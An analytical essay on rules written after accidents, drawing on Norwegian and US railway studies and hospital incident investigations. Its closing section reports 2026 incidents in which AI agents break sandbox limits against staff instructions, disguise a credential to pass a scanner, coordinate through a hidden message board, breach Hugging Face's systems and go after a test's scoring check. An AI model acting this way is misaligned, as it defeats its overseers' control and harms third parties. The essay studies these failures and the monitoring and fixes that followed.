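Accidents had become too rare to guide safety work, so Norwegian railways asked staff to report incidents as well. These range from a train passing a stop signal by a few metres to a cracked window or a dead light bulb. Staff filed 2,722 reports in 2002 and 15,995 in 2011, nearly six times as many, while train traffic grew by 18%.

Elvik and Voll suggest three possible explanations. Hazards may have been getting out of control, in which case accidents should eventually increase. Staff may have become more alert and dealt with hazards sooner, in which case accidents should decrease. Or staff may have started reporting things they had always seen, once they learned that managers wouldn't hold the reports against them.

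To choose between these, Elvik and Voll looked at accidents per report. This ratio fell steeply until 2007, which they took as a sign of better control, and then stopped falling. But it also falls if people just report more. Norway had 35 accidents in both 2002 and 2011, yet the ratio went from one accident per 78 reports to one per 457. Accidents became rarer in between, with only 12 in 2007, but Elvik and Voll think those years may have been unusually lucky. They call the evidence inconclusive, though they conclude that the extra reports were not a sign of growing danger.

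The number of reports has kept rising. *Årsrapport 2025*, the annual report of Norway's rail regulator, Statens jernbanetilsyn, gives 30,026 for 2023 and 37,247 for 2025, including trams and the metro. Accidents and serious incidents involving trains fell from 888 to 846. The regulator sees this drop as a sign that its requirements for safety management, technical upgrades and reporting are working, but chance alone could easily produce a difference of 42 between counts of this size.

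These totals also depend on what the regulator includes. Statens jernbanetilsyn's *Sikkerhetsrapport 2019 for tog, trikk og T-bane* (2020) starts with about 35,000 reports for 2019 and counts 26,600 after removing duplicates, suicides and collisions with animals. Many duplicates arise because the track owner and a train company both report the same fault. After adjusting for traffic, the regulator found no significant change that year in accidents, serious incidents or minor incidents.

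An AI developer that starts logging its agents' failed attempts will have the same difficulty, because its incident count will jump in the first year even if the agents behave as before.

### Drivers who rely on automatic brakes

Between 2006 and 2011, trains in Norway passed a stop signal almost 700 times a year. In 574 of those cases, the signal was faulty and the track was clear. In another 28, a traffic manager had changed the signal too late for the train to stop. Drivers passed a signal that correctly showed an occupied track only about 90 times a year, and some of those cases were at very low speed in a yard. None of the thousands of cases since 2000 had led to a collision. Elvik and Voll worry that this teaches drivers that passing a red signal is harmless.

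A driver's mistake at a signal is usually harmless because the railway has several other barriers. On electric lines, both the driver and the conductor of a passenger train check the signal before departure. Traffic managers watch all the trains on a panel and can phone a driver or cut the power. Most lines also have automatic train control. Equipment in the track detects when a train passes a warning signal, about a kilometre before the stop signal, and calculates the train's speed. If the train is going too fast to stop in time, the system applies the brakes.

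Some drivers began to treat this emergency system, automatic train control (ATC), as an ordinary way of stopping. One told interviewers that "you use ATC now and then for automatic stopping". The railway made a similar adjustment when it simplified departures for freight trains, which have no conductor to double-check the signal. Elvik and Voll regard the simplification partly as a way to cut costs and partly as reliance on the later barriers.

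Such habits don't necessarily cancel the barrier's benefit. Suppose automatic braking stops 99 out of 100 trains that would otherwise overrun a signal, but drivers who trust it make three times as many errors that would cause an overrun. Overruns still fall by 97%. But if the same drivers make as many errors on a line without automatic braking, overruns there triple. Elvik and Voll expect drivers to be more careful when they know they don't have automatic braking. Their evidence for the habit comes from interviews, which can't show how common it is.

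### A parking brake that caused one accident and could have prevented another

Norwegian railways had a rule that staff should apply the parking brake to any train left standing for more than four hours. In March 2010 a set of empty container wagons stood in the Alnabru freight yard in Oslo, held only by a brake in the track. An operator in the control tower released that brake by mistake, and the wagons rolled down to the harbour. The parking brake would have held them. Investigators found that nobody at the yard had ever followed the rule. The staff didn't know about it or understand the reason for it, and the yard had gone nearly forty years without a serious accident.

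In 1993, a driver set off in a heavy diesel locomotive with the parking brake still on. After about ten kilometres he noticed smoke, stopped, climbed out and released the brake. The locomotive rolled backwards before he could get back in, and a few kilometres later it hit a local train and killed several people.

Elvik and Voll conclude that a routine is unreliable if it depends entirely on memory, because people can forget to start or finish it. A stricter parking-brake rule would make the Alnabru accident less likely but give drivers more chances to repeat the 1993 one. A device that stops a locomotive from moving off with its brake on would avoid this trade-off, and is the kind of fix Leveson would look for first.

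The Alnabru rule also shows why the number of rules can overstate how much protection they provide. Aerossurance's *A Railroad's Cult of Compliance* describes an American example. An Amtrak train hit engineering equipment on the track in 1988, and one recommendation was to use a device that makes the signalling system treat a stretch of line as occupied. Amtrak's rules came to require it. After another accident in the same town, federal investigators found that managers had not issued the devices to the night foreman, so the workers on the track that night had no more protection than before the rule.

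### Workers who rewrote the rule book

If nobody knows or follows many of the rules, a company might do better with fewer. Three American railways and a river barge company, American Commercial Barge Lines, tried this from around 1990, and the Federal Railroad Administration sponsored a study of the results.

These carriers asked workers to decide which rules to keep, whereas a technical writer usually revises the rule book under managers' direction. A "core" rule, which applied to everybody, had to describe the only proper way to do something and be possible to follow every time. Rules for a single craft, such as track maintenance, were kept separate.

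| Carrier | Items before | Rules after |
|---|---|---|
| American Commercial Barge Lines | 400 | 125 |
| CSX | 900 | 222 |
| Kansas City Southern | 742 | 678 |
| Canadian National/Illinois Central | 1,360 | 686 |

CSX ended up with 17 core rules, plus another 19 for the staff who ran its trains. Kansas City Southern's old book had mixed 742 items together, and the new total was only 9% lower, with 17 core rules and about 660 craft rules. Almost 100 of the craft rules were for clerical staff, who had not had a rule book before. But each worker had far fewer rules to follow, with 110 for train staff and 244 for track workers.

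The "before" totals are inflated because they include policies, training material and job aids as well as rules. The list may also have shrunk while some rules grew longer or moved to another document, and the researchers didn't check for this. Shortening a rule can also drop part of what it covered. Two old welding rules banned carrying matches or cigarette lighters near sparks, and listed what workers could and couldn't use to light a torch. The new rule, to use only approved flint strikers, is much easier to remember, but it doesn't ban carrying a lighter near sparks.

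People at the carriers mostly approved of the change. They told the researchers that workers followed the new rules more often and got on better with managers. The researchers asked for compliance records to check this but did not get them.

Researchers obtained data from three carriers on how many workers per 100 full-time staff suffered a reportable injury, illness or death. They compared each carrier's trend before and after it started rewriting its rules with the trend in the rest of the industry. This was their planned test, and it found no effect at any of the three.

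When the researchers presented this result, safety managers told them they had used the wrong start date. The managers said the real change had come a year earlier, when senior managers began to address workers' distrust. One carrier, for example, had started to train people who broke rules instead of punishing them. When the researchers repeated the analysis with the earlier date, Kansas City Southern's injury rate went from rising by about 0.15 a year to falling by about 0.36 a year. The change relative to the industry had a p-value of .07, which means a difference at least this large would appear about 7% of the time if nothing had really changed. CSX's early improvement was not clearly different from the industry's, and its injury rate was rising again by the late 1990s. The barge line showed no benefit.

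The researchers point out that the data had suggested the new hypothesis, so the same data couldn't properly test it. They had only eight yearly figures for Kansas City Southern, and the rate rose again in 2002. They also tested three carriers. At the 10% threshold they used, at least one of three independent tests will show an effect about 27% of the time when none exists, and trying a second start date makes a false result more likely still. Kansas City Southern had also been getting worse while the rest of the industry was improving, so it might have recovered anyway.

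Even if the improvement was real, it began in 1999, and the carrier didn't start rewriting its rules until 2000. So the early improvement must have come from how managers treated workers, not from a shorter rule book.

Injuries did not obviously jump at any of the three carriers, which may be the most useful result for a company afraid to remove rules. It is only mildly reassuring, because the small samples could have missed a moderate increase. The study also measured harm to staff, so it provides little evidence about the rules that keep trains apart. The reduction in rules at CSX may not have lasted either, since the company bought about half of another railway, Conrail, in 1999 and added Conrail's rules to its own.

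### Why old rules survived a reform in Norway

Norway tried to reform the rules that keep trains apart. Its railways had built up these rules from experience since 1854, and drivers and traffic controllers had to know them to qualify. By the 1990s the rules had grown complex. *When safety science meets the practitioners*, by Almklov, Rosness and Størkersen, reports that a new director of health and safety criticised them as very comprehensive and partly in need of modernising.

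Reformers wanted each project to analyse the risks first, then set rules about outcomes, such as keeping two trains off the same stretch of track, and only then work out any detailed instructions. A doctoral thesis, *Revising rules and reviving knowledge* (2006), describes four projects that were supposed to work this way. All four abandoned the plan and started from the existing detailed rules and what railway staff knew, using risk analysis as a supplement. The thesis calls this "reverse invention". Almklov and colleagues report that members of the project that revised the traffic rules did not fully trust the official method to keep trains safe.

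All four projects ended up combining rules that set goals with rules that give detailed instructions, for practical reasons. A driver and a traffic controller often have to act quickly with little chance to talk, so each needs to know what the other will do, and they can't work that out from a shared goal. The staff who had to follow the rules also wanted clear instructions.

This supports the claim that old rules preserve lessons, including some whose origin people have forgotten. It doesn't show that every old rule deserved to survive, because the projects judged new proposals against existing railway knowledge, which gave the old rules an advantage. The thesis also found that asking why each rule existed brought a lot of knowledge back into use, but that the projects tended to write it up in abstract terms, without the context future readers would need to understand it.

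### What two collisions taught the railway

Find and fix is based on the assumption that people learn something new from an accident. Braut, Solberg and Njå (2014), in *Organizational effects of experience from accidents*, looked for new insights after Norway's two worst train collisions of recent decades, at Tretten in 1975 and Åsta in 2000, and concluded from the documents they examined that neither accident had produced any. The Tretten report recommended technical barriers against human error. The Åsta report recommended continuing with modern safety management, which the railway had already begun to introduce. People took each accident as confirmation of changes they had already agreed on.

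The history of the Åsta line fits this. Twenty-five years after Tretten, the line still had no automatic train control, which might have prevented the Åsta collision. The head of the traffic safety office had warned senior managers about this in two meetings in 1995 and in memos in 1996 and 1997. They did nothing, and the managing director later couldn't remember receiving the 1996 memo. Almklov and colleagues suggest that the warnings might have had more effect if a reorganisation in 1993 had not moved the traffic safety office two levels down the hierarchy. This seems hard to test.

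The official commission blamed basic failures of safety management. Whichever explanation is right, the railway already knew about the danger, and the accident created pressure to act on it. Almklov and colleagues write that afterwards safety management gained money, recognition and the attention of top managers, and staff became more willing to change how they worked. These were real benefits, but it took a harmful accident to bring them about, when a memo may already have contained the lesson.

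Evidence from American freight railways suggests that companies often learn from other companies' accidents. In *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, Dahlin and Baum (2007) analysed accident costs at the largest carriers from 1975 to 2001. When a carrier's accident rate moved away from its target in either direction, the carrier learned less from its own accidents and more from those of other carriers.

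Dahlin and Baum (2025) returned to the same industry and period in a later chapter, *My Accident or Yours?*, and found that carriers learned more from other companies' accidents than from their own. The lessons reached them mainly through recommendations from outside agencies and through regulation. This is the best evidence from railways that rules written after accidents do some good. But a recommendation can call for new equipment instead of a new rule, so the finding doesn't show that longer rule books helped.

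### Did the rules bring the accident rate down?

Accidents have also fallen over the long term outside Norway. Evans (2022), in *Rail Safety*, reports that the rate of fatal train accidents per train-kilometre fell by 5.4% a year between 1990 and 2017, ending 77% lower. Over the same decades, rule books in Norway and the United States grew so large that railways launched programmes to rewrite them. This combination of fewer accidents and more rules is the hardest to interpret. None of these studies tracks the number of rules year by year, so nobody can check whether the railways or periods with the most new rules also improved the most.

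Equipment very likely explains part of the fall in railway accidents. ETSC's *European rail accident rate declined by 80% since 1990* (2021), a summary of another analysis by Evans, reports that collisions, derailments and the resulting deaths fell by around 6% a year between 1990 and 2019. Trains passing stop signals caused 40% of the accidents in the 1990s but 21% in the 2010s. Evans attributes this drop to systems that brake a train automatically.

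A fall of 6% a year adds up to about 70% over the twenty years between the two decades. Given the change in shares, accidents caused by passing a signal must have fallen by roughly 85% and all other accidents by roughly 60%. Automatic braking could explain the first fall but hardly the second, so better track, maintenance, training and rules may also have contributed. Braking systems also need rules, such as what a driver should do when one fails, so equipment alone doesn't account for even the first fall.

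The fall in accident rates may have stopped, at least for now. UIC (2024), the international railway association, reports that serious accidents per train-kilometre declined from 2006 to 2019 but rose after 2020. The pandemic made traffic in 2020 abnormal, but the increase continued through 2023. UIC also found that trains were passing more stop signals per kilometre. However, Cyprus Mail's *EU railway fatalities fall 10.8 per cent to 750 deaths* (2025) reports that deaths in the European Union fell in 2024. Norway's plateau in the 1980s is also a reason not to read too much into a few bad years. But railways presumably had no fewer rules in 2023 than in 2019, so a large rule book is evidently not enough to keep accident rates falling.

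## What hospitals show about rules written after harm

It is harder to make rules work in hospitals than on railways, because patients vary far more than trains and doctors and nurses often have to act before they know which rule applies. Hospitals also keep written records of their investigations into serious events, and researchers have classified nearly 3,000 of the changes that investigators recommended.

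A rule written after harm prevents a repeat only if it reaches the staff it concerns, they follow it, and following it makes a difference.

### More guidance than staff can read

*Evidence based medicine*, an essay on the movement to base treatment on research, cites figures from Allen and Harkins (2005), who examined one 24-hour period of emergency admissions at an acute hospital. The hospital admitted 18 patients with 44 diagnoses, and 3,679 pages of national guidelines applied to their immediate care. Reading them would have taken an estimated 122 hours, or nearly seven hours per patient. This exaggerates the problem, because doctors learn much of the material in training and don't need to reread it for each patient. Still, each page added after an incident lengthens a set of guidelines that is already too long for anyone on duty to read.

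Hospitals add their own rules to the national ones. In *Breaking the rules*, Carthey, Walker and colleagues (2011) counted between 192 and 457 policies and guidelines on the internal websites of three London trusts, the organisations that run National Health Service (NHS) hospitals. They estimated that 75 applied to treating one elderly patient with a broken hip. The head of an anaesthetics department would have to follow guidance from 21 organisations. Two of these, the health department and the national guideline institute, had published more than 4,000 documents between them, but neither had a section on anaesthesia.

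Incidents account for only some of this guidance. Much of it comes from research, and trusts needed certain policies to get a discount from their insurer. Carthey and colleagues describe policies written as a "knee jerk" response to an incident, and they blame this habit for trivial rules about wearing Crocs in operating theatres or answering the telephone. But they don't estimate how many policies began that way.

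Staff sometimes break rules for reasons that have nothing to do with attitude. One group of operating theatres stored its policies on a "J drive" that very few staff knew about. A medicines policy ran to 122 pages, and staff complained that they could never find the section on controlled drugs. Old versions also stay in circulation. After a patient died from an injection of vincristine, a cancer drug, into the spine, an inquiry found two versions of the guidelines on the ward. One protocol referred to a more detailed one without giving its name or location.

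Carthey and colleagues conclude that nobody can comply with every rule, yet many employers discipline staff for non-compliance if a patient comes to harm. In *Toward the modelling of safety violations in healthcare systems*, Catchpole likewise argues that managers often treat a broken rule as poor practice or negligence, when more often well-meaning staff broke it while trying to work efficiently in a badly designed system.

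Dangerous work can involve less paperwork than this. Carthey and colleagues contrast hospitals with air traffic control, where fewer bodies write the rules, controllers help draft them, and managers check that controllers have read and understood the current version. An AI agent could read 3,679 pages quickly, so reading time would matter less. Duplicate and outdated instructions would still be a problem, because the agent would have to guess which one its developer meant to keep.

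### Weak and strong fixes

After a serious event, many hospitals carry out a root cause analysis, in which a team looks for the conditions that contributed to the event and recommends changes. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required these analyses since 1997. At one American teaching hospital, a typical team had six to eight members, held one or two meetings and finished within 30 to 60 days of the event.

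The US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for military veterans, ranks the actions such teams recommend. *From safety science to operational reality*, a study of national safety recommendations in England, explains that the ranking reflects how effective an action is thought to be and how much it depends on people continuing to comply. The examples below come from Australian investigations.

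| Strength | How the action works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Changes equipment, software or surroundings, so that less depends on what people do | Alter the electronic record so that only doctors of a certain seniority can authorise changes to the criteria for an emergency call |
| Medium | Changes policies, guidelines or shared working practices | Review the format of the ward's safety meetings |
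| Weak | Tries to change behaviour through training, reminders or sharing lessons | Make sure the relevant department hears what the investigators learned |

The veterans' ranking usually places a new or revised policy in the medium tier, while a ranking from occupational safety places it in the lowest tier, along with training.

*Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) applied the veterans' ranking to all 227 analyses of the most serious events in public hospitals and other health services in Victoria, Australia, between 2010 and 2015. Of 1,137 recommendations, 8% were strong, 44% medium and 48% weak. In 72% of the analyses, the team made no strong recommendation.

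Data from several years later show no sign of a shift towards stronger fixes. Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*, classified recommendations from 300 investigations in Victoria, New South Wales and Queensland, requested for 2022 and 2023. They rated 6% as strong, 51% as medium and 43% as weak. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because they cover more states and count some recommendations under more than one heading.

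In nearly all of the 300 reports, investigators said they had looked at the whole system and not just at individuals. Even so, 47% of the contributing factors they listed concerned people, such as how a team communicated or what a staff member decided, and in 32 investigations all of the factors did. Investigators found an average of about three contributing factors per event. By comparison, Bowditch and colleagues cite research on aviation incidents in which specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment and procedures, found 15 or 16.

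*Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues, 2017) covers all 302 analyses that the American teaching hospital carried out between 2001 and 2008. Only 106 of them included any proposed changes, 499 in all.

| Type of change | Share of the 499 |
|---|---|
| Training | 20.0% |
| Change to a work process | 19.6% |
| Reminding staff of an existing policy | 15.2% |
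| Change to a policy | 8.8% |
| Counselling staff | 6.8% |
| Change to forms or paperwork | 5.6% |
| Change to the physical environment | 4.8% |
| Change to computer systems | 4.6% |
| All other types | 14.6% |

One of the reminders followed a case in which a surgical team left a sponge inside a patient. Staff count sponges to prevent this. The investigators put the event down partly to human error and concluded that "our counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence", reasoning that could clear any policy after any accident. They proposed to re-emphasise the policy at two meetings.

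These figures also suggest that not every harmful event leads to a new rule. About two-thirds of the analyses proposed nothing, and reminders take up meeting time but add no rules. The hospital's investigators proposed 44 policy changes in eight years, or five to six a year. At that rate, even if every change were a new policy, it would take about 35 years to reach the 192 policies held by the London trust with the fewest. The comparison is rough, since the hospitals are in different countries and some process changes presumably became written rules too. But it suggests that investigations of serious harm are a minor source of hospital rules, and that regulators, insurers and professional bodies write most of the rest.

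Investigators have practical reasons for choosing weak fixes. Health staff interviewed for *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients* said that writing a good recommendation takes time, skill and long consultation with clinical teams, who have little time for it. They also had no easy way to search earlier investigations for ideas that worked elsewhere. Bowditch and colleagues add that investigators are often clinicians without human factors training, and may doubt that managers will pay for what they recommend. Training is also something a ward manager can arrange within a week, unlike a redesign of the electronic record.

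### Did the same harm happen again?

The same kinds of error recurred at the American hospital. Over eight years, investigators there examined 25 cases of objects left inside patients, 13 errors in giving medication and nine procedures on the wrong part of the body. Kellogg and colleagues accept that no hospital can eliminate every such event, but they attribute the repeats to the type and quality of the solutions.

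Their explanation is plausible, but the data can't confirm it. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so 25 cases in eight years is roughly one in 11,000 operations. Even if the rate had fallen by a third, from 15 cases in the first four years to ten in the last four, the counts are so small that the difference could easily be due to chance. Kellogg and colleagues also didn't compare events that led to strong fixes with events that led to weak ones.

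There is even less evidence from elsewhere. Hibbert and colleagues, and Bowditch and colleagues, graded recommendations but did not check whether hospitals carried them out or whether the events recurred. According to *Grading recommendations for enhanced patient safety in sentinel event analysis*, most Dutch hospital executives in one survey confirmed that serious events recur and thought weak recommendations might be part of the cause. But most kinds of event will recur in a large hospital even if each is becoming rarer.

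The ranking rests mainly on engineering experience and expert opinion. In earlier work, Kellogg and colleagues consulted safety scientists and frontline staff on which kinds of solution work and last. Changes to technology and to the institution ranked highest, and counselling and discipline lowest. Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that no trial has tested either root cause analysis or the solutions it produces.

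Aviation and the railways still give some reason to believe the ranking, since terrain warnings and automatic brakes appear to have prevented accidents that training alone had not. But strong fixes can be as inflexible as any other built-in limit, so a hospital that judged its investigators only by their share of strong fixes would encourage them to make the system more rigid.

Hospitals as a whole may not have become much safer during these years. Kellogg and colleagues cite studies in which the rate of harmful events stayed about the same through more than a decade of effort, and Bowditch and colleagues find little evidence that investigating incidents reduces harm. Sicker patients, more complicated treatments and better detection of harm could hide an improvement. But if the rate was flat, hospitals differed from railways, where accidents became much rarer while the rule books grew.

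### Warnings, barcodes and workarounds

A fix built into software still depends on how people respond to it. Prescribing systems warn doctors about allergies, unusual doses and drugs that interact badly. A developer can add a warning after each harmful prescription with very little effort. Van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed research on these warnings and found that clinicians commonly override most of them.

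Overriding a warning can be the right decision. Suppose a doctor sees 100 warnings, of which five matter, and overrides 90. If the ten that the doctor heeds include those five, the system has worked, though it also interrupted the doctor 95 times unnecessarily. If the five are among the overrides, the system has failed in the cases it was built for. The override rate is 90% either way, so a hospital also needs to know which warnings doctors overrode and what happened to the patients.

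A high override rate nevertheless makes the next warning less useful. If few warnings matter, doctors reasonably learn to dismiss them quickly and may then dismiss one that does, a problem known as alert fatigue. As with the approval prompts in Claude Code, each new warning can make earlier ones less protective.

Barcode systems rank as strong because they check a nurse's work at the bedside. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug package, and the software checks that they match. Koppel and colleagues (2008) studied hospitals that used these systems and documented many ways nurses worked around them. Some nurses scanned a spare copy of the patient's barcode, kept on a cart or doorframe, instead of the wristband. Reasons for the workarounds included torn wristbands, drugs without barcodes, failing batteries and emergencies.

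A spare barcode defeats the purpose of the check, because the software confirms only that the drug matches a piece of paper. The record still shows a correct scan, so managers may believe the hazard is gone when the nurse could be standing at the wrong bed. In Leveson's terms, they are controlling the process with false feedback. An absolute ban on giving a drug without a scan would remove the workaround, but it would also stop nurses from treating patients in an emergency. Better wristbands and spare batteries would reduce the need for the workaround without creating that danger.

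Some safety practices may not be worth repairing. Halligan, Janes and colleagues (2023) surveyed health staff in the United Kingdom and Australia for *Identifying Safety Practices Perceived as Low Value*. The practices staff often named as low value included paperwork, duplicated checks and intentional rounding, in which nurses visit every patient at set times whether or not the patient needs anything. One reason staff gave was that a practice served for "covering ourselves".

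The survey was exploratory, and health staff, like construction workers, could be wrong about which practices protect people. In the doctoral thesis *In the name of safety*, Halligan (2023) observes that efforts to stop low-value care have mostly concerned unnecessary tests and treatments. Few researchers have tried to identify and withdraw the safety practices that contribute to clutter, so hospitals have little evidence on whether staff are right.

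### Why the surgical checklist worked in one study and not in another

The surgical checklist is the best-known attempt to turn lessons from past harm into a short routine. In the World Health Organization's version, the team pauses before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. The team confirms the patient's identity, the operation and where on the body it will take place, asks about allergies, and counts the sponges and instruments.

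Haynes and colleagues (2009) found that deaths and complications both fell sharply after eight hospitals in richer and poorer countries introduced the checklist. Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of a checklist, and they reported almost universal use. But Urbach and colleagues (2014) found that neither deaths nor complications from surgery fell significantly across the province after hospitals adopted one.

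Supporters of the checklist blame the way Ontario's hospitals introduced it. At the eight hospitals in the first study, local teams trained their colleagues and encouraged them to use the list properly. A hospital that has to report its compliance can reach nearly 100% by having someone tick the boxes, as the miners did with their hazard cards, while the surgeon carries on without pausing.

Sceptics suspect that the first study overstated the benefit. It had no comparison group of hospitals without a checklist, so other improvements during the same months could have contributed. Staff who know that researchers are watching may also work more carefully in ways unrelated to the list. The hospitals that improve most after any new measure are often those that started with the most room to improve, whereas surgery in Ontario was already fairly safe.

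Suppose, using invented figures, that seven in every 1,000 patients die after surgery, and researchers compare 100,000 operations before the checklist with 100,000 after it. The checklist prevents a fifth of deaths when a team uses it properly, but only a quarter of teams do. The expected number of deaths then falls from 700 to 665. Chance alone commonly moves the difference between two such counts by 37 in either direction, so the researchers would probably report no significant change. If every team used the checklist properly, expected deaths would fall to 560, and the researchers would almost certainly detect the drop.

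Ontario's result is therefore good evidence against a large benefit from requiring a checklist, but only weak evidence against a small one. It also can't show what the checklist does for a team that stops and talks. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to watch operations and compare patient outcomes between teams that paused and similar teams that only filled in the form. Either way, a regulator that requires a practice should not expect the results that enthusiasts got with it.

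### The NHS decides to investigate less

Investigating every serious event takes staff time that a hospital could spend on making changes. England's NHS still required it under its Serious Incident Framework. Staff reviewed each serious event within 72 hours and then investigated further, with 60 working days to complete a comprehensive report on serious and complex cases. Critics complained that this had created an industry of investigations with little evidence that they worked.

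NHS England launched a replacement, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, in March 2020. National requirements and each organisation's own priorities now determine which events need a full investigation, and many serious ones no longer do. Investigators are supposed to examine how people, tasks, equipment and the organisation interact rather than search for a root cause. The wider safety strategy combines Safety-I, which learns from harm, with Safety-II, which learns from ordinary work.

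Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking*, compared investigations at one large mental health trust before and after it adopted the new framework in 2023. They analysed all seven full investigations completed in the year from January 2024, and seven chosen at random from the 28 completed in the year from January 2022. They graded the recommendations on the occupational safety ranking, whose weakest tier is administrative controls.

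| | Old framework | New framework |
|---|---|---|
| Full investigations in a year | 28 | 7 |
| Recommendations per report analysed | About 8 | About 19 |
| Administrative controls | 82% | 89% |
| Design controls, such as physical barriers | 14% | 10% |
| Removing or replacing the hazard | 4% | 1% |

The reports themselves improved. Challinor and colleagues scored them from 0 to 2 on several qualities. The average score rose from 0.86 to 2 for involving the people affected, and from 1.14 to 2 for using a systems approach. However, NHS England had designed the scoring tool for the new kind of report, which put the old reports at a disadvantage.

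The recommendations did not become stronger. The share in the weakest tier rose from 82% to 89%, a change small enough to be chance, particularly with only seven reports from each period. The incidents also differed, as all seven later investigations concerned deaths, including two homicides, while the earlier ones also covered a medication error and an act of aggression. The trust was still new to the framework.

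The total number of recommendations may still have fallen. If the seven older reports were typical, the 28 investigations in the earlier year produced about 228 recommendations, compared with about 135 in the later one. By the same estimate, recommendations above the weakest tier fell from about 40 to 15. The trust seems to have reduced new paperwork by investigating less often, but also lost some useful proposals. Whether patients were better off depends on what staff did with the time they saved, which Challinor and colleagues did not measure.

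They suggest that strong fixes are particularly hard to find in mental health care. An alarm on top of a door can help prevent a patient from using it for a suicide attempt, because the door is a fixed and known hazard. But most of the danger comes from risks that change from day to day and from judgements that staff make with patients.

Under both frameworks, investigators mostly recommended additions. Recommendations to update a policy or procedure rose from 5% to 18% of the total, and recommendations for new compliance checks rose from 4% to 11%. Challinor and colleagues sorted the recommendations into 19 types, and Kellogg and colleagues used a similar list for the American hospital. Neither list has a category for withdrawing a rule, although a policy update could include a withdrawal.

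## Whether AI failures return after they are fixed: the evidence of 2026

The researchers who graded hospitals' fixes rarely checked whether the same harm happened again. OpenAI published enough about its failures in 2026 for outsiders to follow several of them from incident to fix to result. A failure can return because the fix didn't work, in which case the developer needs a better one. It can also return because nobody had applied the fix where the failure happened next, in which case the developer needs to extend it.

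Before July, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors already covered a large majority of its staff's use of coding agents and many of its biggest training runs, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But OpenAI had concentrated on coding and paid less attention to the research systems where it trains and tests new models.

### The model that kept trying

One incident that year involved an OpenAI model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, staff told it to post its results from a public benchmark only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The benchmark's instructions were to submit results publicly, and the model followed those instead. Earlier models had given up when faced with the sandbox restrictions, but this one spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox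 and published the results. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model disguised the credential until the scanner no longer recognised it.

OpenAI paused access and made the changes described earlier, including a monitor that follows whole sessions. It then replayed a small set of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop. It did no damage because it timed out, so its low severity was partly luck.

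OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before it published this account on 20 July, and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards since then. This is probably the best example from 2026 of a developer learning from an incident and fixing what it found. The evidence is still thin because it covers only a few weeks, OpenAI gave no counts, and the replay used the sessions that had prompted the fixes, so it did not test for new kinds of failure.

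Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, praised OpenAI for the pause but objected that the model was still trying to get around its restrictions. Monitoring can catch more of these attempts without making them less frequent, and Mowshowitz warned that a developer that keeps patching "the marginal issue over and over" is sitting on a time bomb. OpenAI also retrained the model, and found that training it to remember instructions kept it within bounds for longer. But the company didn't publish how often the model attempted something forbidden before and after, so readers can't tell whether the attempts became less frequent.

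### A repair that lasted two days

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, suffered the breach that prompted most of OpenAI's later changes. In July OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks, to measure how well several models could break into software. It was mainly testing an internal research model that it never intended to release. To see the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its products have. The agents had no direct internet access and were supposed to work separately, but they could fetch software packages through a shared internal service.

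Agents had been misusing that service since the spring. In May some began leaving notes on it for other agents, and on 26 May some used it to reach the internet. By late June agents had gained administrator rights over it. On 4 July their activity overloaded the service and it went down. Over the next two days responders removed a shared credential, blocked known vulnerable routes, limited the requests agents could make, and brought a rebuilt service online. The tests resumed on 7 July.

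The repair fixed the flaws that the responders knew about. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists three failed attempts on 6 July to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service. But shortly after midnight on 8 July, when the service had been online for about 47 hours, agents got out through a separate, previously unknown flaw. By the afternoon they also had a new message board, which relied on a different feature of the service.

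Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems to look for solutions to their test tasks, copying four private code repositories and obtaining some internal data. Other agents worked their way into OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July, when staff stopped the tests because of an alert. The next day staff connected the agents to the breach, which Hugging Face had made public on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

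This is close to what Yudkowsky predicted for systems that search for whatever option a fix has left open. The responders had closed particular routes, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for others. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Agents facing a task they couldn't do, with a very large allowance of computing time and little tendency to give up, looked for other routes.

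Many of the agents kept attacking Hugging Face after they had already obtained the correct answers by cheating. They had read the public version of the test's scoring program, which also checks whether the agent used the intended method, and they were trying to satisfy that check. OpenAI's own version didn't include it, so the extra attacks gained them nothing. In this case, the agents' belief in a stricter check made their cheating more elaborate and more harmful. Developers should bear this in mind when they add a check without removing the motive to cheat.

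The research model had also learned some of these habits in training, which took place during the weeks when the first message board was available. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that produced the model and found that agents probed their surroundings more often as training went on, and that some were rewarded for it. They also shared data with each other without permission more often. Rebuilding the package service did not address these learned habits.

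Communication between agents also makes a fix less effective if it works on most agents but not all. Some agents found the message board, judged the activity unethical and declined to take part. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Suppose each of 500 agents has an independent 1% chance of finding a way out and shares what it finds. The chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99%, and then all of them can use it. A developer that tested agents one at a time would see a 1% failure rate and could easily think the problem was nearly solved.

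### The warnings that went nowhere

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged activity in the research systems. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using the package service as a message board, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.

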